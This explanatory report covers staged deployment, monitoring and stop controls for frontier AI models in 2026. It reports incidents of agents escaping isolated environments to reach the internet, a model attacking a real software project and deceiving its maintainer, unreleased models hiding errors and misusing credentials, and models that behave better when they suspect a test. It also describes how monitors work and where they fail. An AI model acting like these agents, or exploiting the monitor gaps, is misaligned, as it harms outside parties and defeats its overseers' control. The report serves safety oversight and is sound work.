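To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. On a set of attempts to talk it into helping, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. An attacker can keep rewording a request, so OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone. Classifiers also check requests, and accounts that look risky get stricter rules. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, giving it first to a small group of testers and then to defenders approved through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

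OpenAI attached a monitor to Astra to guard against the model's own unwanted actions. It checks the model's reasoning and actions and halts work that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the user may be asked to review the action before the task continues. When a company calls the model from its own software, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with security.

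After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a regression test by taking the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and placing tempting targets around them. In the results OpenAI gave on September 1, Sol went after those targets in 56% of runs that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did and still solved some tasks honestly. However, a model that recognised the targets as a test might also leave them alone.

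Fortune (2026) reports that the rollout began in early September. Within three weeks, an agent in training had again reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be cut off.

### The unfinished Preparedness Framework

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would revise the framework it had used to rate Astra. Constantin notes that most of the framework dates from December 2023. The existing text covers some of what happened, because a Critical rating requires safeguards during development even if there are no plans to release the model. But the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was not rated Critical, and OpenAI had no plans to release it.

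OpenAI set out its new rules in several documents. For Astra, it introduced the compulsory alignment test before wider internal use and repeated its promise to slow or stop work on systems it can't protect sufficiently. On September 28 it was still writing a framework to codify its training practices. In November it described its current safeguards from training to release. Outsiders can piece these documents together, but it's hard to tell which statements are binding rules and which only describe current practice.

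There is also some doubt about who does the assessing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

### The UK institute's incident

The Mythos 5 incident described earlier happened in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in. The UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's model with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model tried to attack a real software project and used deception to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

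The institute built a replay of the incident. Mythos 5 had often assumed that its targets were simulated, so in the replay the researchers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the task. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this did not lower the rate of attacks. Better labels on the test environment would therefore not have prevented the incident.

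Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same situation, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes their good behaviour weaker evidence. But Mythos 5 treated the belief that nothing was real as permission to attack, so if a model like that suspects a test, its results could look worse than its ordinary behaviour.

### Who gets access first

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the main protections change from stage to stage, according to the Japanese news account 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

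| Stage | Use | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, tests and research in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use the model for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

Isolation matters most at the beginning because the model hasn't finished its safety training. Research can also involve more agents than any customer would use. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work on one famous mathematical problem, too many for anyone to read everything they did.

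At the public stage, a developer can release the model to everyone but keep its most dangerous abilities for approved users, as OpenAI did with Astra. It can also start with a small share of customers, though a small trial can miss rare failures. If a fault occurs in one session out of 1,000, a trial with 300 sessions has about a 26% chance of revealing it, and a trial with 3,000 sessions has about a 95% chance. If the furniture shop let ten employees try the refund button for a week, it could learn a lot about confusing messages but almost nothing about fraud, because the employees wouldn't be trying to commit it.

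### What to log and when to stop

A log has to let someone reconstruct what happened. For the shop, that means recording the customer's messages, what the assistant read, each tool it called, the amount it paid, any human approval, and the versions of the model and instructions. OpenAI's guidelines call for records of agents' work that nobody can alter.

OpenAI's research monitor starts with detectors that use little computation and inspect the model's internal activity at every token. It passes suspicious cases to slower systems that examine the whole sequence of actions. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. After public release, investigators also look for patterns across accounts that checking a single conversation could not reveal.

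Monitors have to be accurate because even a low error rate adds up over a long task. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000, and flags steps independently, an agent that takes 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one needless pause. Users who see a pause in most tasks will learn to dismiss it without checking. OpenAI made the first monitor for its long-task model deliberately cautious, then tuned it to interrupt less. Each such adjustment changes a safeguard, so developers need to rerun the old failures as a regression test.

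The team should decide in advance what will stop the rollout. The shop might switch off refunds after a single payment to the wrong person, or after complaints double in a day, and let the employee on duty switch them off without asking a manager. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also aims to raise the alert within 30 minutes of detecting the problem, so about an hour could pass between detection and the pause.

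In the September 20 case, according to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started to look at it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. OpenAI has since described a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their programs, and the models also stop if the control itself fails. The control is useful, but its speed matters little if people take hours to give the order. The September guidelines address that delay more directly, by having training pause automatically when nobody answers a priority alert in time.

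### Withdrawing a feature or a version

Switching off one tool or permission is usually the quickest way to stop harm, because replacing the model takes longer, as the GPT-4o rollback showed. If a model never reached customers, the developer can lock away its weights, as OpenAI did with the research model from the Hugging Face incident.

A sudden stop can cause problems. If a monitor ends the task after the shop's assistant has paid a refund but before it has recorded the payment, the customer may be paid twice. The shop should test in advance what happens when it interrupts the assistant at each step.

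Withdrawal cannot undo some consequences of a failure. OpenAI quickly took down the result that its long-task model had posted in public, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record entries on the benchmark credited it, including one from an agent running on a Claude model. The leaked material was a useful technique for training small models, but deleting the post would have achieved just as little if it had contained customer records or a method of attack.

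### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic slowed development and releases, though no incident of its own explains why. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

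The 14-day wait adds a stage inside the company, where a faulty model could affect its successors. An outsider with access to the dates could check the wait, whereas the hold on releases ends when Anthropic decides that its filters are good enough. Two weeks may be long enough to detect a fault that appears in ordinary work. But in the Hugging Face case, 54 days passed between the agents' first unintended internet access and the security alert that exposed the intrusion, so without monitoring, a two-week wait would have ended long before anyone noticed. OpenAI's present monitor might have caught the activity in the first few days.

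The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is a good reason to doubt that the delay gives the world much more time. But the delay's stated purpose was to give Anthropic six weeks to fix problems, and the estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic can fix in that time.

### Learning from limited use

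Developers can't test for behaviour that nobody has imagined. OpenAI's long-task model passed the existing tests, then failed in ways that staff noticed only because they were using it. Because access was limited and monitored, OpenAI could pause the model, and it based the tests it wrote afterwards on real work. Longer testing before anyone used the model might have found the same problems, but only if the testers had thought to give it hours of work and a reason to break a rule.

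The argument is much weaker for harms that nobody can reverse. After a mistaken refund, a developer can pay the money back and improve the system, but it can't safely wait to see whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. It has to test for such abilities before giving anyone even limited access, and if it can't rule the danger out, it needs strong safeguards from the first day.

Internal use is also a form of deployment. Once a model leaves OpenAI's research environment, it can access the internet and the company's chat and source code, and OpenAI regards this step as a large change in risk. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* describes further cases in which unreleased models hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online during training and evaluation. The Next Web notes that Europe's incident-reporting rules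 may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the work at Hugging Face.

An internal test can also put people outside the developer at risk. Neither Hugging Face nor the maintainer in the British case had agreed to take part. "Limited" usually refers to the number of people with access, and by that measure the Hugging Face tests were about as limited as possible, since no customer was involved. To judge how much harm a trial could do, a reviewer has to ask what the system can reach.

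Staged releases and pauses depend on monitoring, which has gaps. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents had weaknesses as of July. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of that monitoring relies on models writing down their reasoning, which newer models do less reliably. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four outside groups that will examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will be able to look for unmonitored runs, which were the main gap in July.
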